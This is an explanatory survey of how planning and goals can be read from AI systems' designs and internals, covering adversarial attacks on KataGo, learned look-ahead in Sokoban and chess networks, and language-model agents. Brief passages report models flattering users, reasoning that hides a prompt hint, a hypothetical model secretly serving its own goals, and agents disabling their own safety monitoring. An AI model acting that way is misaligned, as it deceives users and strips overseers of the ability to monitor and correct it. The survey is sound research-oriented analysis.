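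The researchers trained each attacker through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's moves as training data. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attackers instead used KataGo's network to predict its moves. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. Each attacker started with random weights and played against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions.

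The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker left stones scattered in areas that KataGo seemed to control. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead, but the rules required KataGo to capture them before the area would count, so it lost when the attacker passed too. KataGo had trained with those rules, so it failed at its own objective, not just under rules the attackers chose.

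Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They then trained a new attacker, which used a different method. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring around some stones, then captured the ring. This *cyclic* attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo using 4,096 *visits*, or search simulations, per move. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

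More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won 82% of games against an opponent using a million visits a move and 72% against one using ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games at each setting, the difference between the two win rates could be chance, but both are clearly below 97%.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a losing game, and often fell sharply just one move before the attacker captured the ring. Without further training, the cyclic attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, without access to its network or any other computer help. He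 also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. Later versions learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further, and it won 47% of games against one of the improved versions at 4,096 visits.

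Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the kind of network KataGo uses. KataGo has a *convolutional network*, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. They built a program around a *vision transformer* instead, a network in which any part of the board can directly affect any other.

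For each defence, they trained new attackers:

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
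| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the program had 4,096 visits. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker that won 65% against the December 2023 version won 27% at 65,536 visits. But the attackers still needed relatively little training. The one that won 81% was trained with less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat.

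The "gift" attack differs from the others. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule makes illegal. Someone who knew this about the design would probably have expected KataGo to avoid the mistake.

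A commenter on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that Go programs had learned something close to the right concepts, which worked in training but failed under attack, and wondered whether there were only one or two faults to fix or a huge number. Tseng and colleagues' results don't clearly support either answer. Most of the successful attacks involved a ring, which suggests a single persistent fault. But programs that learned to handle one kind of ring still failed against slightly different ones, although people find all of them about equally easy to handle. Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses.

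No defence that holds up against newly trained attackers appears to have been published since. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, still gives the 97% result as an example of how vulnerable strong game-playing programs can be. Tseng and colleagues thought training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, because each known attack was easy to defend against.

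### Trying to win and winning

The attacks refute the prediction that KataGo will beat any opponent who plays Go badly. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because a higher rating always implies a better than even score. A rating earned in ordinary games is weak evidence of how a program will do against an opponent trained specifically to exploit its mistakes.

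KataGo is not instrumentally efficient relative to people who know about the attack. A novice can learn from a short explanation how to defend against it, and can then point to a better move than the one KataGo plays.

It is less clear whether the attacks also count against the claim that KataGo is trying to win. One could argue that it is instead trying to reach positions its network scores highly, which are usually also winning positions. On this view, KataGo achieves its goal in a cyclic game until the last few moves.

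In KataGo, as in AlphaZero, the search uses the result under the rules instead of the network's score when it reaches the end of a game, and training corrects the network towards such results. KataGo would therefore choose a line that ended in a certain win over an unfinished position that its network wrongly scored at 99%, so the high scores in cyclic positions are better understood as mistaken forecasts of winning than as a separate goal.

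This argument works only if there is an actual result that the search can reach and training can learn from. Suppose a program never sees a final result and compares futures only by its learned evaluation. Its designers could still say that the evaluation was *meant* to measure winning, but nothing in the program would treat a high score for a lost position as an error. It would then be more accurate to say that the program was trying for whatever the network scored highly.

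Even for KataGo, knowing the goal is not enough to tell whether it will achieve it. For most of a game, its search stops far short of the end, so its choices depend on its network's estimates. An opponent can beat it by steering the game into positions where those estimates are wrong. KataGo's code and networks were open to everyone, and enthusiasts and professionals had been using it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until they trained a program to look for them.

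## Planning that appears in training, and whether it decides the action

Programmers wrote the searches in KataGo, AlphaGo and MuZero, so anyone who reads the code can confirm that these programs compare possible futures. A network that turns a situation directly into an action has no search code, and someone judging it by its design might assume that it acts without comparing possible futures.

That assumption can be wrong, because training can produce a planning procedure that no programmer wrote. Researchers have found one in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and signs of one in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. They have also found thousands of chess positions where Leela's network computes the winning move and then plays a different one. So the selection premise can hold for a program with no search in its code. The control premise can also fail for a reason that reading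 the code wouldn't reveal.

### How researchers look inside a network

Each layer of a network turns one set of numbers into another, and researchers call the intermediate numbers *activations*. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training, so the activations are the natural place to look for a plan.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained their *probes*, which are small classifiers, on networks' weights. Researchers can also train probes on a network's activations to predict a fact, such as a move the network will make later. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain that information. To check that the probe isn't working out the answer by itself, researchers usually compare it with one trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information,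 just as you can tell from a car engine's temperature how hard someone has been driving, though warming the engine wouldn't make the car go faster.

*Activation patching* tests whether the information affects the output. Researchers run the network on two similar inputs, such as a chess position and a copy with one pawn removed so that the best move no longer works. They then run the original position again, but replace the activations at one point in the network with those from the altered position. If the output changes a lot, the activations at that point carried information that the choice depended on.

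*Ablation* can be much finer than in the AlphaGo experiment, which removed whole components. Researchers can set a single activation or connection to zero and see what changes. In *steering*, they add numbers to the activations to push the network towards a particular behaviour. Almost any large enough change will make a network malfunction, so researchers need to compare the effects with those of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

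### A Sokoban player with no search

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play levels with four boxes. They used *model-free* reinforcement learning, which means the network was given no rules or search procedure and, unlike DeepMind's MuZero, has no part trained to predict the results of actions. The network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each action, using the same weights each time. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99% of levels it had not seen before.

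Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, just because of how it worked inside. They tested whether the agent could handle unfamiliar situations, learn from few examples and make good use of extra time. An agent trained on levels with four boxes did only 3.5% worse on levels with seven. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels also rose by about 5% when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, even though nothing on the board changed while it waited.

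Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and studied how the extra time helped. In some levels, placing the first box too soon blocks the others. Without extra time, the agent placed that box about four steps too early. The agent often gained time on its own by walking in a circle before a push it couldn't undo.

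One would expect this behaviour from a planner, but it doesn't show how the agent chooses its actions. A collection of habits could also work better when the network has more steps in which to apply them.

### Reading and changing the agent's plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. The definition doesn't require a separate model of the world, so it can apply to the Sokoban agent.

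The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. Each probe received only the activations at the matching place in the network, yet it predicted these directions far better than probes given the board itself. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

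Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route was short but blocked, and a longer one replaced it. In another, the planned target for one box changed. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes came to match its later actions more closely.

To find out whether the routes affected behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases. In levels where the route was for a box, it pushed the box along the long one in 80.6% of cases. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%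 of cases respectively.

The researchers had designed these simple levels for the test. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on hard levels in 2024. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action accordingly in up to 82.5% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for changing the predicted direction of the agent. The agent's future steps were fairly easy to read from its activations, but that information had much less influence on what it did. The plan that influenced its actions was mostly about the boxes, whose movements a probe could predict up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

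### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number for every square of the board. They identified 59 of these grids as *path channels*, which store the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

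When the researchers erased the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path channels.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
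2. On each pass, it extends the paths by a square or so. A high number for "right" on one square raises the number for "right" on the next. Other connections allow turns, but they are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The connections that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, which erases the stretch leading to the obstacle and lets another route take over.
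4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

The researchers tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both appeared at first, but one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers used what they had learned to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

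Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and choosing the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that the agent didn't do this, because they could find no values attached to the plans. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested that the numbers in the path channels act somewhat like values. They called the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

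The agent forms competing routes and drops the ones that lead into obstacles, so it chooses pushes partly because of where they lead. This satisfies the selection premise for the boxes, even though the agent doesn't compare complete futures as AlphaZero does and its code contains no search.

However, inferring the agent's evaluation from its reward would be a mistake. The path channels don't record the length of a route, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and that route then suppresses its rivals. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who thought it compared lengths would have predicted its choices correctly in most levels, but not in that one.

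Other details of the design gave some reason to suspect planning before anyone looked inside the network. It repeats the same calculation many times, its memory has the same layout as the board, and players who don't look ahead do badly at the puzzles. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without memory, but they left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

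### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines its policy network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its *attention heads* copy information between squares. Each head has 4,096 *attention weights*, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other.

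In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both players. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, it should have some information about the rook move before it chooses. Jenner's team guessed that the network would store this information on h4.

The researchers tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For patching, they made small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. To pick out details that matter only to a player who looks ahead, they kept the changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's.

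They measured the effects in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds the network assigns to the correct move. Lowering the log odds by 1.5 divides the odds by *e*^1.5, or about 4.5. This would reduce a move's probability from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to about 18% (odds of 1 to 4.5).

Patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in one of the later layers, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. In the same layer, patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered one and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

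One attention head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This usually had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues cut the connections out of the third move's square in the heads for the piece that would land there, so that the network couldn't use them to work out what that piece would do next. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the same connections in the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

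In these experiments, the researchers didn't describe the full procedure. They also chose unusually difficult positions, so the network may look ahead much less in an ordinary game. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle. The selection premise requires a comparison, but a network could consider a good continuation without comparing it with others.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

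Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied Leela's look-ahead over more moves and tested whether it considered alternatives. Probes detected some information about the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth). Their accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on a random network. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also did so from later moves. It responded to particular patterns of squares at any point in the sequence, which suggests a general method rather than a separate rule for each distance. This head mattered most in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in the rest.

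To study alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. So the network's choice between two moves depends partly on what might follow each, which is close to what the selection premise requires.

Cruz nevertheless could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A strong human player may recognise a standard mating attack at a glance, including the squares the pieces will need later, without calculating. If Leela had learned many such patterns, future squares would also matter in the patching experiments. Cruz proposed testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. Patterns learned from ordinary chess would help less if the new rules changed what followed from a move,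 so the test would be like moving the bar in Dennett's mouse experiment.

### Solutions that the last layer discards

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same chess network, Leela. Their paper, revised in 2026, gives the clearest evidence that a network can plan without the plan deciding its action. They used the *logit lens*, which shows what a network would output if its later layers added nothing. For Leela, this gives a ranking of the moves at every layer.

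In one puzzle that Leela solves, the early layers favour captures, a later layer favours checks, and another favours a quiet rook move. The final output is the correct knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in the middle layers but not in the final output. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*.

They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles using the same kind of selection as Jenner's team, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore finish the winning line but didn't start it. Almost half of these lines ended in checkmate.

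A correct move in a middle layer could be luck, because the rankings in these layers have little in common with the final one and a network with many layers has many chances to produce the right move. To rule this out, the team repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square was again unusually important, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Setting the one attention weight to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final calculation in that layer removed it from first place.

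### Learned caution

In 87.3% of the puzzles where the network discarded the winning move, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

They measured this preference with the hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favoured would change each term on average. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the later ones increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

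The researchers then steered the network against this caution. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the activations that most increased its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction just before the last layer. They chose the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. The network then found the solution to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

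Caution probably explains much of this. In the set of 10,000 puzzles, though, the steering restored discarded solutions and also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Overall it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so anything that makes a network bolder should help somewhat. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution began with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann's team checked whether the Stockfish terms worked only because they picked out such moves. Terms that were better at picking out such moves also tended to be better for steering, but three of the four safety terms worked better than this alone would predict.

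The calculations in the last layer that spoil some brilliant moves evidently also prevent many more bad ones. A network that played the moves favoured by the second-to-last layer would be about 600 Elo points weaker, and would be expected to score only about 3% against the full network.

### What the network was trained to prefer

Leela's training objective would have rewarded the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up in training, though they probably never did. Leela's policy network learns to match the move probabilities produced by the engine's own search, as AlphaGo Zero's does. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle to find the probabilities the network would have been trained to match. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the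 puzzles. If the search had favored safe moves instead, the network would have been following its objective by choosing them, and the evaluation premise would have failed rather than the control premise.

Leela has a second output, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output also favoured the correct move, giving a higher chance of winning to the position after it than to the position after the move the network chose. The network may not have had this comparison when it chose its move. The researchers had to make each move on the board and run the network again, which amounts to a very short search from outside.

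An investigator who found the look-ahead in Leela's middle layers and assumed that it decided the action would predict the winning move in all 8,648 positions and be wrong every time. It is reasonable to say instead that nothing overrode a choice, because a network chooses only when it produces its final output. The middle layers are then unfinished work, and the network as a whole weighs look-ahead against caution, but this description doesn't make the move any easier to predict. AlphaGo's resignation rule also broke the link between search and action, but anyone could have found that rule in the code. Leela's caution is spread through its weights, and the researchers still can't say exactly how the network implements it.

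### The cost of correcting it with search

When Leela plays as a complete engine, its search can overcome the caution if it has enough time. Sandmann and colleagues measured how often the engine found the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles, using either the full network or the move probabilities from the layer before last:

| Search limit (positions) | Full network | Layer before last |
|---|---|---|
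| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a limit of one position, the engine plays the policy network's top move, so the full network fails on every puzzle by definition. With a limit of 2,048 positions, it solves nearly all of them. But the last layer increases the search needed to find the solutions. The full network does only slightly better with 32 positions than the earlier layer does with eight.

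A network that acts without a search has no such correction. Sandmann's team argues that similar overrides could occur in any model that learns general preferences from broad examples, and cites studies of language models whose late layers replaced correct answers that could be read from earlier layers. But while the team found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, they steered and ablated only one, so they can't tell how much of the effect is due to chess, to that kind of network or to training in general. The Stockfish terms are also only a human approximation of what the network has learned about safety.

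## What the design of a language-model agent reveals about its goals

AlphaZero's code contains a search, a rule that scores a win as +1, and a network trained to predict that score. A language model's code contains nothing comparable. A *language model* is a network, usually a transformer, that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To write an answer, a program repeatedly runs the network, picks a likely fragment and adds it to the text. A *language-model agent* is a language model inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as "move left" or "open this file," and adds the results to the model's text.

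The same code could run an agent that helps customers or one that swindles them. The two agents differ in their weights, which nobody can read as a list of goals, and in the text they receive.

### Where the goal comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a model with only this training is not goal-directed, although it can act for a goal that someone writes in its prompt. If the prompt describes a person who wants a high price for a used car, the most likely continuation is what such a person would write. If the prompt describes the buyer instead, the same weights will produce arguments for a low price.

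Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions, and use reinforcement learning to favour answers that people rate highly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this training typically makes a model goal-directed. Knowing what the training rewarded allows some predictions. For example, a model rewarded for approval may learn to flatter users, and researchers have found that such models tend to adjust their answers to match what the user seems to believe.

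But these rewards are not used after training. AlphaZero's search uses its network to score every new position, and an engineer can print the scores. A language model generates an answer using only the probabilities of the next fragment of text. A command may be probable because the network has forecast a good result, because similar commands earned rewards in training, or because people often write that command in that context. Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, and may compare several options there. If the reasoning determines the answer, this makes part of the selection visible.

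Making Deep Blue play to lose would have required putting a minus sign in front of its evaluation function. Rewriting one sentence of a language-model agent's instructions may be enough to reverse its goal, but training can leave tendencies that the new sentence doesn't remove, such as a habit of refusing certain requests. Predicting the agent therefore requires knowing both its instructions and what training has done to its weights.

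### Goals stored as sentences

Some programs built around language models keep the agent's goals in a file that anyone can read. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this makes such agents much easier to understand than agents trained by reinforcement learning alone.

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language-model agents. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that includes an occupation and goals. The surrounding program records the inhabitant's observations as sentences, then has the model rate the importance of each and draw general conclusions from them. The model also writes a daily plan, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for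 him. Anyone who opened his file could have read both the goal and the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to open chests with keys. The training environment had many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved the agents to a place with many keys and few chests, the agents turned out to have the goal of collecting keys as well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted that a language agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it needed, because a good language model understands that keys are merely a means of opening chests.

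A goal written in an agent's memory file is good evidence of what the agent is pursuing only if it governs what the agent does. The language model turns the written goal into action, so it could break that connection. One way this might happen, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered, is that a future model develops goals of its own and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers are steering an agent. They added that the model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory file, where people could find it.

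The other possibility was that the written reasoning was not the real reason for the answer. Researchers had found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would argue for an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 had not made the same mistake when they tried similar prompts on it.

The first reply no longer applies to many agents, since developers now often tell a model that it is controlling an agent. The point about memory is stronger, because a scheme that takes days usually has to leave some record, although a reader might not recognise it. But a bias in the weights needs no record. It can affect every decision in the same way, as Leela's caution did, while the file still contains the intended goal.

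### Walking to the letter G

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how far a written goal governs a model's actions. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, square text grids in which A marked the agent's position, G the goal, and # a wall. The prompt, which was the only part of the program that specified a goal, told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned briefly before choosing each move.

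The researchers made 300 grids, which measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes, and ran the agent ten times on each. All its moves were optimal, meaning that they lay on a shortest route, when the grid had no walls, and 66.6% were optimal in the mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the agent's performance. This suggests that it was responding to the position of the letter G rather than habitually heading for a particular side.

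The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Only about 3% of its moves on these grids were non-optimal, though, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. Another test had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. An agent indifferent to the key might take that route about half the time, but this one picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

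These results count against the prediction that a language agent will collect keys only when they are useful, at least for a small model given little time to reason. The researchers conjecture that associations from training interfered with the written goal, since keys usually mean progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys work even when there was no door and included the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door." The agent may therefore have been following the prompt too literally. If so, the text did govern the action, but someone who read only the stated objective would have missed the part of the prompt that led to it.

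### Wrong goals and wrong maps

When the agent made a bad move, it might have been aiming at something other than G, or it might have been wrong about where things were. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best probes identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but recovered the walls much less clearly.

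The researchers worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with what the agent did:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of real mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
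| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Averaged over the five sizes, 82.5% of all moves and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers concluded that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, these moves resemble AlphaGo's bad reply to Lee Sedol, which was a mistaken attempt to win.

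The 57.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a move can easily be right on a wrong map. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal. The real grid, with an average of 86.9%, also accounted for the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid. The decoded map is therefore at best a rough copy of the information the model was using, and the model still had the original grid in its prompt.

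The researchers attribute part of the gap to limiting the probe to one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed three or more candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But adding candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, so some improvement would be likely even if the extra positions were meaningless.

The team also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model reasoned, their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares. After the model had reasoned, accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%. The researchers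 suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout of the grid and towards the immediate choice.

None of this shows that the agent used the decoded map. To test that, the researchers patched in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different move was correct. Patching any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 attempts, while patching every layer at once did. But patching every layer at the grid's symbols is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid, and patching every layer just before the answer is nearly the same as copying the other answer, so neither result reveals which internal information the choice depended on. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could make the agent follow a different route by changing the plan in a single layer.

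Even the company that trains a model may be unable to say why the model acted as it did. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its safety monitoring, and that the company had no "satisfying explanation" for this.

### A design meant to have no goals

A program's design might also show that it has no goal. This is the idea behind *Scientist AI*, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper as a safer alternative to agents. The system would answer questions about the world with probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

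Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI they propose would have few ways of acting and no goals. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, though its designers could have given it the opposite preference.

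A system trained only to give accurate probabilities involves no such choice. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today, and the predictor gives rain a probability *q*. If its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, its average score is

0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

which is highest when *q* is 0.7. If the trainers counted every rainy day twice, the 0.7 would become 1.4 and the best answer would rise to 1.4/1.7, or 82%. Bengio and colleagues would say that this second predictor has a preference.

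The plan includes several measures to keep the system from developing goals. The system trains on a fixed set of data, so it can't raise its score by changing the world. It treats each sentence in its data as something somebody wrote, which may or may not be true, so that it learns to explain people's aims and errors instead of imitating them. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. It also favours short theories, halving a theory's initial probability for every extra bit needed to state it. Adding ten bits of hidden instructions would therefore make a theory initially 1,024 times less probable.

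A system can have a goal even if one of its parts has none. By this definition AlphaGo's value network had no goal, because it only predicted who would win. But the search used those predictions to choose winning moves. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent in a similar way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. Arbital points out that in many proposed uses of question-answering systems, people would ask for plans and then carry them out.

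### Predicting planners without becoming one

A more basic objection is that a system can't predict planners accurately unless it can plan. Vinge's Principle implies that a system that predicted Kasparov's every move could play as well as he does, so it must be able to work out which moves are strong. Leaving search out of the code would not prevent the system from planning, since the Sokoban network learned to plan without built-in search. Another worry, discussed on Arbital, is that optimising anything hard enough may produce a system that chooses by consequences. Natural selection, for example, favoured only reproduction but eventually produced people, who make plans.

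Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply that predicting what agents will do is different from making predictions in order to influence what happens. A predictor might calculate that a rook sacrifice wins, and give the move a probability of 80% if Kasparov is playing but 2% if a beginner is, because the beginner would miss it. In both cases it works out the consequences of the move, but it doesn't choose its answer for the effects that answer would have. The selection premise would then apply to the player being predicted but not to the predictor.

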